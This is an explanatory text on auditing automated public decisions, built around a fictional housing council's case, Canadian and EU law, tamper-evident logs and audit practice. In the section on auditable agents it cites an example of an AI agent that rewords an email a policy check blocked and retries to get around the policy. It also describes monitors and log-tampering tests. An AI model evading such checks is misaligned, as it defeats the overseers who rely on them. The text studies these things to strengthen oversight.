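Much of a case happens outside the software that decides part of it. When Costa refused a flat, she emailed her physiotherapist's advice to Harrowmere, and a caseworker interviewed her by phone. The program then applied paragraph 6.2 to three yes-or-no facts and suspended her. A letter, a request for review and possibly a court case followed.

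*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows its approach from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. It treats a decision as a process that begins before anybody decides and continues through the decision's effects. Both the human and the technical steps in that process need records. Explaining the model isn't enough, because the fault may lie in how staff use it. The paper also describes *unwitting opacity*, where the people who build and run a system don't think to record the human steps around it.

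### Where a case changes hands

At Harrowmere, each handover needs its own record:

| Handover | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to data field | The document, who classified it, and the reading of the rule they used | A caseworker types "no" for a physiotherapist's email |
| Interview to case notes | The questions, the answers and anything the applicant disputed | The notes keep only the answers that fit the form |
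| Program to caseworker | The result, the rule version, the facts used and any blank fields | The screen displays "suspended" but not the blank |
| Caseworker to letter | The caseworker's reasons and the exact text sent | A template supplies a reason that nobody relied on |
| Letter to appeal panel | The whole file, including documents the program never used | The panel receives only the data fields |
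| Panel or court to program | The ruling, who must act on it and what they changed | The next weekly run suspends the applicant again |

Discretion can't be reduced to a data field. Suppose paragraph 6.5 of Harrowmere's scheme lets the council lift a suspension "in exceptional circumstances". Under English law, a public body with such a discretion can't refuse to consider using it. The software can remind the caseworker of paragraph 6.5 and prompt them to give reasons, but a person has to consider Costa's circumstances.

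The paper file and the digital record can easily differ. Costa's email may be in the document store while the field for medical advice contains "no". The program reads only the field, so she gets a letter saying that she sent no medical evidence. If the panel reads the email and allows her appeal but nobody changes the field, the program will suspend her again.

The council should keep both records and add a dated correction, because overwriting either one would destroy evidence. The email is the best evidence of what Costa sent, and the field is the best evidence of what the program used. The letter also matters because courts are reluctant to let a public body replace its stated reasons later. In *Ermakov*, a homelessness case from 1995, the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend its decision on grounds that contradicted its letter.

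How much of this to formalise depends on the stakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises them to document human oversight in every case and to use more formal and robust processes where the risk is high. Canada's federal government applies the same idea through a scoring system.

### Canada's directive

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to Canadian federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that help an officer decide as well as systems that decide alone. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of a client's file. Harrowmere's scoring model would be covered if a Canadian federal department used it.

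Many encoded statutes would fall outside Canada's directive on automated decision-making, because its guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The exclusion is sensible for an age limit, but somebody has to judge whether a rule is straightforward, and the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme also looked like a calculation. The Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, is outside the directive because of its founding statute.

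Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The scoring works like this:

```
raw impact score    0 to 169, from the risk questions
mitigation score    0 to 77, from the safeguard questions

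current score  =  raw score            if mitigation is below 80% of 77
               =  raw score less 15%   otherwise

Level I    0% to 25%        Level III  51% to 75%
Level II   26% to 50%       Level IV   76% to 100%
```

Suppose a department assesses a model like Harrowmere's, and take the percentage to be the current score divided by 169. Three versions of the assessment give different results:

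| Assessment | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risks known | 95 | 61 | 95 | 56% | III |
| One more point for safeguards | 95 | 62 | 80.75 | 48% | II |
| Some risks unknown | 83 | 61 | 83 | 49% | II |

One extra point for safeguards lowers the level because 62 is just over 80% of 77. Unknown risks lower it because the tool tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for risks it means that a department can get a lower level by knowing less about its system. Questions about data account for up to 55 of the 169 points, and a department that buys a model may well be unable to find out what data the supplier used.

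The bands also have small gaps. Raw scores of 85 and 86 both fall between 50% and 51%, so their level depends on a rounding rule that the published table doesn't give.

### What each level requires

The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Progress on AI in government*). The requirements below come from the Secretariat's 2024 draft of that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The adopted version numbers some provisions differently, and its wording may also differ.

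| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide; people check quality and can override | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that the department uses a system | Same as Level I | Notice that also points to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
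| Explanation | General account of the system | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The previous version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice at Level I. Both versions require that every client be told how to challenge a decision, whatever the level. The draft adds that recourse must be timely, effective and easy to access. It also requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. A department can then learn from an appeal even if the person who appealed only wanted her own decision changed.

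In the example above, the extra mitigation point therefore has a large effect. At Level III, a person has to make the final decision, and at Level II the system may make it alone. (Adopting the safeguards that a level requires doesn't lower the level by itself. The department has to complete a new assessment.)

Peer review might catch a badly completed assessment. Reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness and ethical problems, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). But peer review begins at Level II, so an assessment that wrongly produces Level I does not get reviewed.

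The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a system that helps prioritise active claims, which suggests how few safeguards Level I could involve under the older rules. The system's raw score of 30 put it in Level I, and there was no peer review and no notice to claimants. Although the system only changed the order of work, a claimant whose file moved down the queue might have wanted to know why.

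There is little evidence on compliance. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the federal employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the national police have completed assessments. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet but that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which gives staff views and not an official position, found gaps in the publication of peer reviews and the timing of assessments.

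None of this yields a compliance rate, because that would require a count of the systems that ought to have an assessment.

### When a score is already a decision

Canada's directive applies no matter how much an officer contributes to a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower, restricting only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision.

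The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations. A woman whom a lender had refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had produced her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

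The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, a gap in the law would leave applicants without an explanation. SCHUFA would owe none because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The British government relied on a similar distinction before the ruling. *When is a Decision Automated* recounts that the Home Office defended a tool for sorting visa applications by arguing that the tool only allocated applications and didn't decide them. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case. Such a tool can still affect the decision, for example if officers then examine one stream of applications more sceptically than another.

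Harrowmere has the same problem. The caseworker calls the household at the top of the list and nobody considers the one in 90th place, so the score effectively decides the outcome for that household. The council could still argue that a person decides, because a caseworker makes every offer. *SCHUFA* doesn't bind English courts, but they may take it into account, and whether a person was meaningfully involved also matters under UK law.

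The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

### The explanation a person is owed

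Once a score counts as an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer couldn't afford it.

The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, as Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* summarises. Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025) adds that the company must describe the process and rules it actually applied. A general description of credit scoring therefore isn't enough, and neither is a complex formula, because few people could use one to challenge a decision. The court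 suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned it. Under the EU ruling, the company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the secret. Rödl & Partner's *France* also describes balancing the two interests.

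Take Ms Reid's score of 31. To meet both rulings, Harrowmere's procedure would have to store:

- the score, the version of the model, and every item of her data that the model used, with the values it had at the time
- what the caseworker looked at before acting, and whether she departed from the score
- a copy of the model that the council can still run, or a contractual right to have the supplier run it
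- the explanation that the council sent her
- the model's confidential details, in a form that a court or regulator could inspect

The second item answers the question in *SCHUFA* of how strongly staff rely on the score, which only the council knows. Statistics on how often caseworkers follow the model would help too. If they did so in 998 of 1,000 cases, the council would struggle to argue that a person made the decisions.

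The council can use the runnable copy to explain Ms Reid's score. For example, it could find that she would have scored 44, enough for Band B, if she had been on the register for four years instead of one. She would learn much more from that than from the weights alone, and she can check it and dispute it if, say, the council has the wrong date for her application.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act divides duties between the developer of a system and its deployer, according to Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Under laws of this kind, the deployer may be responsible for explaining the system to people and handling their requests. A deployer that has to answer such requests will need information from the developer, so it should secure access to that information in the contract. Mayer Brown, a law firm writing for companies that buy AI agents,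 doesn't set out what a refused applicant can demand under the Act.

### One appeal, three repairs

Suppose Harrowmere suspended Costa on 24 March 2026, and the panel allows her appeal on 10 September, two weeks before the six months end. The reason she won determines what the council has to put right.

The panel may find that a caseworker overlooked the physiotherapist's email and typed "no" for medical advice. A caseworker then corrects the record with a dated entry that changes "no" to "yes", and the same version of the program now returns "not suspended". The rule was sound, so the council doesn't need to reopen other people's cases. It should still find out how the email was missed, since a fault in the shared inbox could have affected other applicants.

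Or suppose that Costa had no medical advice and refused the flat because her mother was dying nearby. The program applied paragraph 6.2 correctly to the correct facts, but the panel decides that the circumstances are exceptional. The repair is an exception for one person:

```
applicant    Costa
program      suspended under para 6.2 (correct)
exception    suspension lifted under para 6.5
decided by   appeal panel, 10 September 2026
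reason       refused in order to care for her dying mother
facts        medical advice: no (unchanged)
```

The last line helps prevent false entries. If the form has no place for exceptions, a caseworker who wants to help can get the right result by changing medical advice to "yes". The record would then contain a false statement about Costa's health, which another officer might rely on when matching her to a flat. The council also couldn't count how often it makes exceptions, and a large number would suggest that paragraph 6.2 needs changing.

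The council also needs legal authority for the exception. Section 166A forbids it to allocate housing outside its scheme, so a panel can't make an exception out of sympathy alone. Without paragraph 6.5, the council would have to amend the scheme.

In the third version, the caseworker read the email and typed "no" because the council accepted advice only from doctors. The panel rules that "medical advice" includes advice from a physiotherapist. Correcting only Costa's record would leave the wrong reading in place for everyone else, so the council has to change the rule and re-examine every case the old one may have affected.

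For Ms Reid's fellow hostel residents, the council could run the corrected program on stored records, because the homelessness findings were correct and only the rule was wrong. That doesn't work here. Caseworkers applied the doctors-only reading when they filled in the form, so the stored "no" is itself a product of the old rule, and any version of the program will return the same answer. The council has to go back to the documents. With invented numbers:

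```
suspensions while the old reading applied                      140
  "no" for medical advice, but a health document on file        31
    document contains advice from another health professional    9
      council had agreed to adapt the flat                       2
suspensions to overturn                                          7
```

The two people with agreed adaptations stay suspended because the last exception in paragraph 6.2 still applies to them. A field for the adviser's profession would have spared the council most of this work.

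Overturning a suspension doesn't restore the flats an applicant missed. The council can rebuild the 24 weekly lists issued since Costa's suspension and work out whether she would have been offered a flat. Other families now live in those flats, so the most the council can probably do is give her priority for the next suitable one, if its scheme allows that.

The panel may have no power to change the council's software or its guidance to staff. It should therefore state in its ruling which of the three repairs it requires, and send the ruling to a named person who can make the change by a fixed date. A court ruling against another council could require the same search even if nobody at Harrowmere had appealed.

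The search will still miss some people. Suppose an applicant phoned in April, learned that only a doctor's letter would count, and never sent the advice she had from her midwife. Her file contains no health document, so she isn't among the 31. The council can find her only by writing to everyone it suspended under the old reading and asking whether they had advice they didn't send.

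## Records and audits

Harrowmere had to reopen 31 files because the stored "no" for medical advice didn't show how the rule had been interpreted. An outside auditor would have more difficulty than the council's staff, who could at least ask the caseworker. An audit is a structured examination of evidence to determine whether a system or organisation met stated norms, so it depends on what somebody chose to record months earlier.

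### What an outsider needs

Suppose a language model had proposed the facts from Costa's file and a caseworker had confirmed them. To reconstruct her suspension, an outsider would need seven things:

| Item | Costa's record | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Refused: yes; medical advice: no; adaptation agreed: no | Run the rule again |
| Rule version | Paragraph 6.2, with the reading "doctors only" | Tell a wrong rule from a wrong fact |
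| Model version | The model's name and settings | Test whether the model misses such emails |
| Verdict | Suspended for six months | Compare the program's result with their own |
| Action | Left off the list of 30 March; letter sent | Find out whether staff followed the verdict |
| Person responsible | The caseworker who confirmed "no" | Ask why |
| Time | 24 March 2026, 10:42 | Establish which law and which rule applied |

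The program's verdict and the action taken need separate entries in the record because they can differ. For example, a program may return "suspended" while an officer offers the applicant a flat anyway.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out similar requirements for AI agents. They write the result of an audit as five parts:

```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

s   the action under audit
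c   the context in which it happened
ν   comply or violate
r   the person or component responsible
σ   what protects the record from alteration
```

An action can look innocent without its context. In one example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email that a person has approved. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent then changed the text and tried again. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

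A check on a stored record has three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the result is always undecidable. For instance, if the log of Harrowmere's agent contains the date of every closure but not the date of any letter, nobody can tell from it whether any closure obeyed the 28-day rule, even if the log has 10,000 entries. A council can therefore check before launch that the log has every field its rules mention.

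### From commissioning to investigation

The seven items describe one decision. They don't explain why Harrowmere bought a scoring model, or which past allocations the supplier trained it on. Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if its records let somebody examine all of it, and they divide the process into four stages. For the scoring model, the records might include:

| Stage | Useful records |
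|---|---|
| Commissioning | The problem the model was meant to solve, the impact assessment, and the contract, including any right to audit the supplier |
| Model building | Where the training data came from, how the supplier filled gaps in them, which factors it chose or rejected, and the test results |
| Decision-making | The data that went in, the score that came out, what the caseworker saw, and what happened to the applicant |
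| Investigation | Earlier audits, the changes that followed, and who has had access to the logs |

English courts already review human decisions in much this way. A court usually asks whether an official followed a proper process, such as considering every relevant factor and no irrelevant one, rather than whether the outcome was the best one. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often apply the same test to a model without understanding its parameters, by examining the chosen factors and the training data. A list of factors would reveal whether the supplier had included applicants' surnames, but the reviewer would also need the test results for each group to detect *proxies*, such as a postcode that tracks ethnicity.

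The records have to describe what staff actually do. Harrowmere's manual may require caseworkers to read the file before accepting a score, but that requirement is poor evidence that they read it.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording too much can hide the important parts, and that detailed logs about vulnerable people are dangerous if they leak. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. A judge and a software engineer may need different extracts from the same log.

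From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. Logs for remote biometric identification must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies only the purposes of logging, and the provider chooses which fields to record. A provider's log could therefore include every score accurately but omit the version of the rule that turned scores into bands.

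As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months would just have covered Costa's appeal, which she won 170 days after her suspension, but not the later search for everyone who lost a place under the same reading. A council in Harrowmere's position should therefore keep its logs for longer.

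### Three records in a chain

Anyone who can edit a log can also edit the evidence. A *hash function* makes such edits visible. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each record also stores the fingerprint of the record before it. Here are three records about Costa, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer):

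```
record 1   physiotherapist's email received; medical advice: no
           previous: none      fingerprint: 4f2a

record 2   suspended under para 6.2, doctors only
           previous: 4f2a      fingerprint: b81c

record 3   letter sent to applicant
           previous: b81c      fingerprint: 09de
```

Suppose Costa appeals, and an officer then deletes the mention of her email from record 1 so that it looks as if she never sent one. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of record 1 now gets, say, e770. Record 2 still contains the original fingerprint, 4f2a, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed record 1. The officer could replace 4f2a with e770 in record 2, but that would change the fingerprint of record 2, which would then no longer match the one in record 3.

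An officer who can rewrite all three records can still produce a consistent forgery, though its last fingerprint will no longer be 09de. The council can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint every evening to somebody outside its control, such as its external auditor. It can also have the logging software sign each record with a secret key that no officer holds. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, logs that only accept additions, logs with a hash chain, and signed logs. Ordinary database tables that staff can edit usually belong at the lowest level.

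A chain that nobody can alter creates a problem when the law requires the council to delete personal data. Harrowmere could keep the physiotherapist's email in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. If the council later deletes the email, the chain stays intact, but the auditor can no longer read the evidence. Nian and colleagues mention hashed summaries and redaction as possible compromises, but say they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

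### What signed logs cost, and what they prove

C-Trace, the monitor for four GDPR principles, logged its decisions, but its tests focused on catching violations. Two 2026 projects examined the log itself more closely.

Nian and colleagues report three studies, all using tools they built. In the first, they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security weaknesses and found 617. They rated 269 of these critical, and 64% of the 617 concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from a language model. These findings measure auditability only indirectly, but a system that lets anyone run commands through an agent probably can't produce a log that an auditor should trust.

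The second study tested Aegis, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so delay is no reason to do without signed logs. But Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than who asked the agent to make it, and responsibility often lies with whoever asked.

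The third study tested a method for auditing agents when the logs are gone. The method plants faint statistical patterns in each agent's choice of words, and someone with the key can use them to work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of word fragments correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's name, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of attribution to agents, compared with at most 4% for rival methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too weak to assign blame.

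Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, add a certificate. Before an agent starts, somebody writes a "contract", a file that states whom the agent acts for, what it may do and until when. A gateway allows or refuses each action, and a recorder seals the result in a hash chain. Afterwards, a program checks five things:

1. A valid permission started the run.
2. The gateway allowed every action that had an effect.
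3. No refused action had an effect.
4. The chain is unbroken.
5. The stored inputs and settings match their fingerprints.

If all five hold, the system issues a signed certificate.

Rhodes and Kang attacked the log by bypassing the gateway and by replacing, reordering or deleting records, with 10,000 trials for each class of attack. The checker rejected every altered log and accepted every unaltered one. Rhodes and Kang say this was inevitable, because each attack breaks a rule that the checker tests. The result confirms that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker stole a key. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore and tested their own prototype on one machine.

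The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. That is 66% of a tiny task and 4% of a batch of 50. A typical log of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day would fill about 330 megabytes in a month. Documents and web pages that the agent read are extra and could multiply the total by ten or a hundred. (Another passage of the paper counts them within the 1.1 kilobytes, which can't be right for long documents.)

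The mathematical part of the paper is more informative than the attacks, because it separates what cryptography can guarantee from what it can't. Provided that the gateway and the recorder are themselves secure, Rhodes and Kang prove roughly this:

```
chance that a false log passes   ≤   chance of a forged signature
                                   + chance of two texts sharing a fingerprint
                                   + chance of an unrecorded action
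                                   + chance of an undeclared input
                                   + chance of a clock error
```

Good cryptography makes the first two terms negligible. The other three depend on how an organisation runs its systems, and the paper gives no figures for them. To prevent unrecorded actions, it proposes that only one component hold the password for making changes, and that this component be required to get a receipt from the recorder before each change. A Harrowmere administrator who keeps a second password to the housing register can close a file without leaving a record, and the chain will still look intact.

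Even a complete and genuine log doesn't show that the agent should have acted. Rhodes and Kang state that a contract which authorises harmful actions yields a valid certificate for a harmful run. Likewise, the caseworker's mistaken "no" in Costa's file would be safe from tampering once it was in the chain.

### Auditing against principles

An auditor can't use a certificate like that to tell whether an organisation lives up to its own values. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe a method in which an auditor compares an organisation's past or present conduct with its stated principles. To audit fairness, for example, the auditor asks how the organisation defined it for a particular system, who chose that definition, and what evidence there is that staff followed it. The method doesn't turn ethics into code, so people still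 have to judge whether the definition was a good one.

Mökander and Floridi followed one such audit at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with over 76,000 employees. In November 2020, the company's board published principles for data and AI, which require systems to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The company then wrote a document that broke these principles into more concrete commitments, such as using inclusive datasets. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm audited the results.

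The two researchers observed the company for 12 months. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours. The auditors used interviews and documents to examine the company's overall arrangements and a selection of projects in depth. Some staff were surprised that the auditors did not test any model, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

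Several of the difficulties began before the audit. Staff at AstraZeneca disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some statisticians objected to new paperwork for methods they had used for decades. The company settled this with a list of examples. The rules cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. This is a sensible way to handle a vague term, similar to Harrowmere's note on who counts as a medical adviser.

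But the list didn't give the company an inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on each business area to identify projects to examine. This is a serious weakness, because a manager might not put forward a troublesome project, and the auditors had no complete list from which to draw a random sample.

There was also a gap in the oversight of purchased systems. The principles called for inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data its suppliers had used. When asked about one system, an employee said the outside partner would have to answer. Mökander and Floridi recommend holding purchased systems to the same requirements and adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures. Otherwise, teams could avoid scrutiny by outsourcing their most sensitive projects.

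The audit also had effects before it began. Managers explained the principles to their teams because they knew that auditors were coming, and business areas set up procedures they had lacked. Parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document on commitments when the audit took place. The most useful discussions came from open questions and follow-ups, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. The company would probably have learned less from a yes-or-no checklist, though it would have been easier to score.

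The study describes how an audit works inside a company, but it didn't measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, although the university administered the money and both researchers disclose the arrangement. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) extends the observation to two years, 2020 to 2022, but AstraZeneca staff who had helped run the programme co-wrote it. Outsiders would learn more from a study of a company that didn't pay for the research, though such a company may have less reason to let researchers in.

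### A norm reduced to a ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows employers to use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has run a quantitative bias test on it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool in advance. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The main number is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 80 men and 50 women:

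```
selection rate, men       80 / 200   =  40%
selection rate, women     50 / 200   =  25%

impact ratio, women       25% / 40%  =  0.625
```

The group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

Many people would compare 0.625 with 0.8 because of guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to select 64 women to reach that level. The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for deciding when to look more closely. An employer below it may be able to show that the needs of the job justified the selection, and one above it may still have discriminated. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes 0.625 has met the city's duty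 to publish, even if the tool breaks another law.

The ratio can also mislead in both directions when the groups are small, because it then mostly reflects chance. If a tool selects two out of five men and one out of four women, the ratio is again 0.625, but selecting one more woman would give women the higher selection rate and men a ratio of 0.8.

Tools that only give scores raise a different problem, because a correct audit can measure a cut-off that the employer never uses. Under the city's rules, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer then interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

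The required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it leaves out age and disability. The norm "do not discriminate in hiring" has thus become "publish these ratios for these groups", which is far easier to check.

It's also hard to check whether an employer has complied. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and in practice the employer is the first to judge whether its tool does. If a company's website has no audit, the company might not use such a tool, might believe that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking the law. A job applicant can't tell which, because employers don't have to publish a reason for having no audit. In Nian and colleagues' terms, compliance is undecidable from the public record.

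### Do audits make organisations better?

Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, raised a more general objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". Mökander (2023) summarises the point in *Auditing of AI* by saying that auditors do look for fraud, but mainly produce comfort. An organisation under audit has a reason to make itself easy to audit by writing policies, filling in forms and appointing committees. These steps do not necessarily improve how it treats people, which is usually harder to document.

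Preparing for an audit at AstraZeneca led managers to create safeguards that hadn't existed before, but one interviewee worried that it was taking attention away from the reason for having principles. Mökander reports that safety audits, which have a much longer history than AI audits, can reduce accidents but can also turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security. A council that has passed its audits may look less carefully at the complaints it receives.

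Power also described a *regress of mistrust*. People who don't trust a company ask for an auditor, and then need a reason to trust the auditor, who may in turn need auditing.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, try to stop this regress by borrowing from financial auditing. In their *criterion audit*, an independent auditor tests a system against public criteria, each precise enough for the auditor to decide whether the evidence satisfies it. Auditors need standard training and accreditation. At least some of the results must be public, and the audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Lam and colleagues used the method for audits under Local Law 144.

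Public criteria are the strongest part of this reply. An outsider can see that a tool passed the tests for sex and race but was never tested for age, and can object. This shortens the regress, because people can judge the test as well as the auditor. The other safeguards are weaker. The audited company is allowed to pay the auditor, under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Lam and colleagues concede that standards for this work are still emerging, and they are affiliated with BABL AI, which sells such audits.

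They also prefer auditors to review the company's tests rather than run their own. This is cheaper, and they argue that auditors judge other people's tests more impartially than their own. But much of Power's objection applies again, because the company produces the evidence. They accept that having auditors test the system directly may guard better against rubber-stamping.

At Harrowmere, an auditor who relied on the council's documents would find a 28-day rule, a log of letters and closures, and a complete chain of fingerprints. If the auditor also picked 50 closed files at random and tried to telephone the applicants, one call might reach somebody who had moved two years ago and still thought she was on the register.
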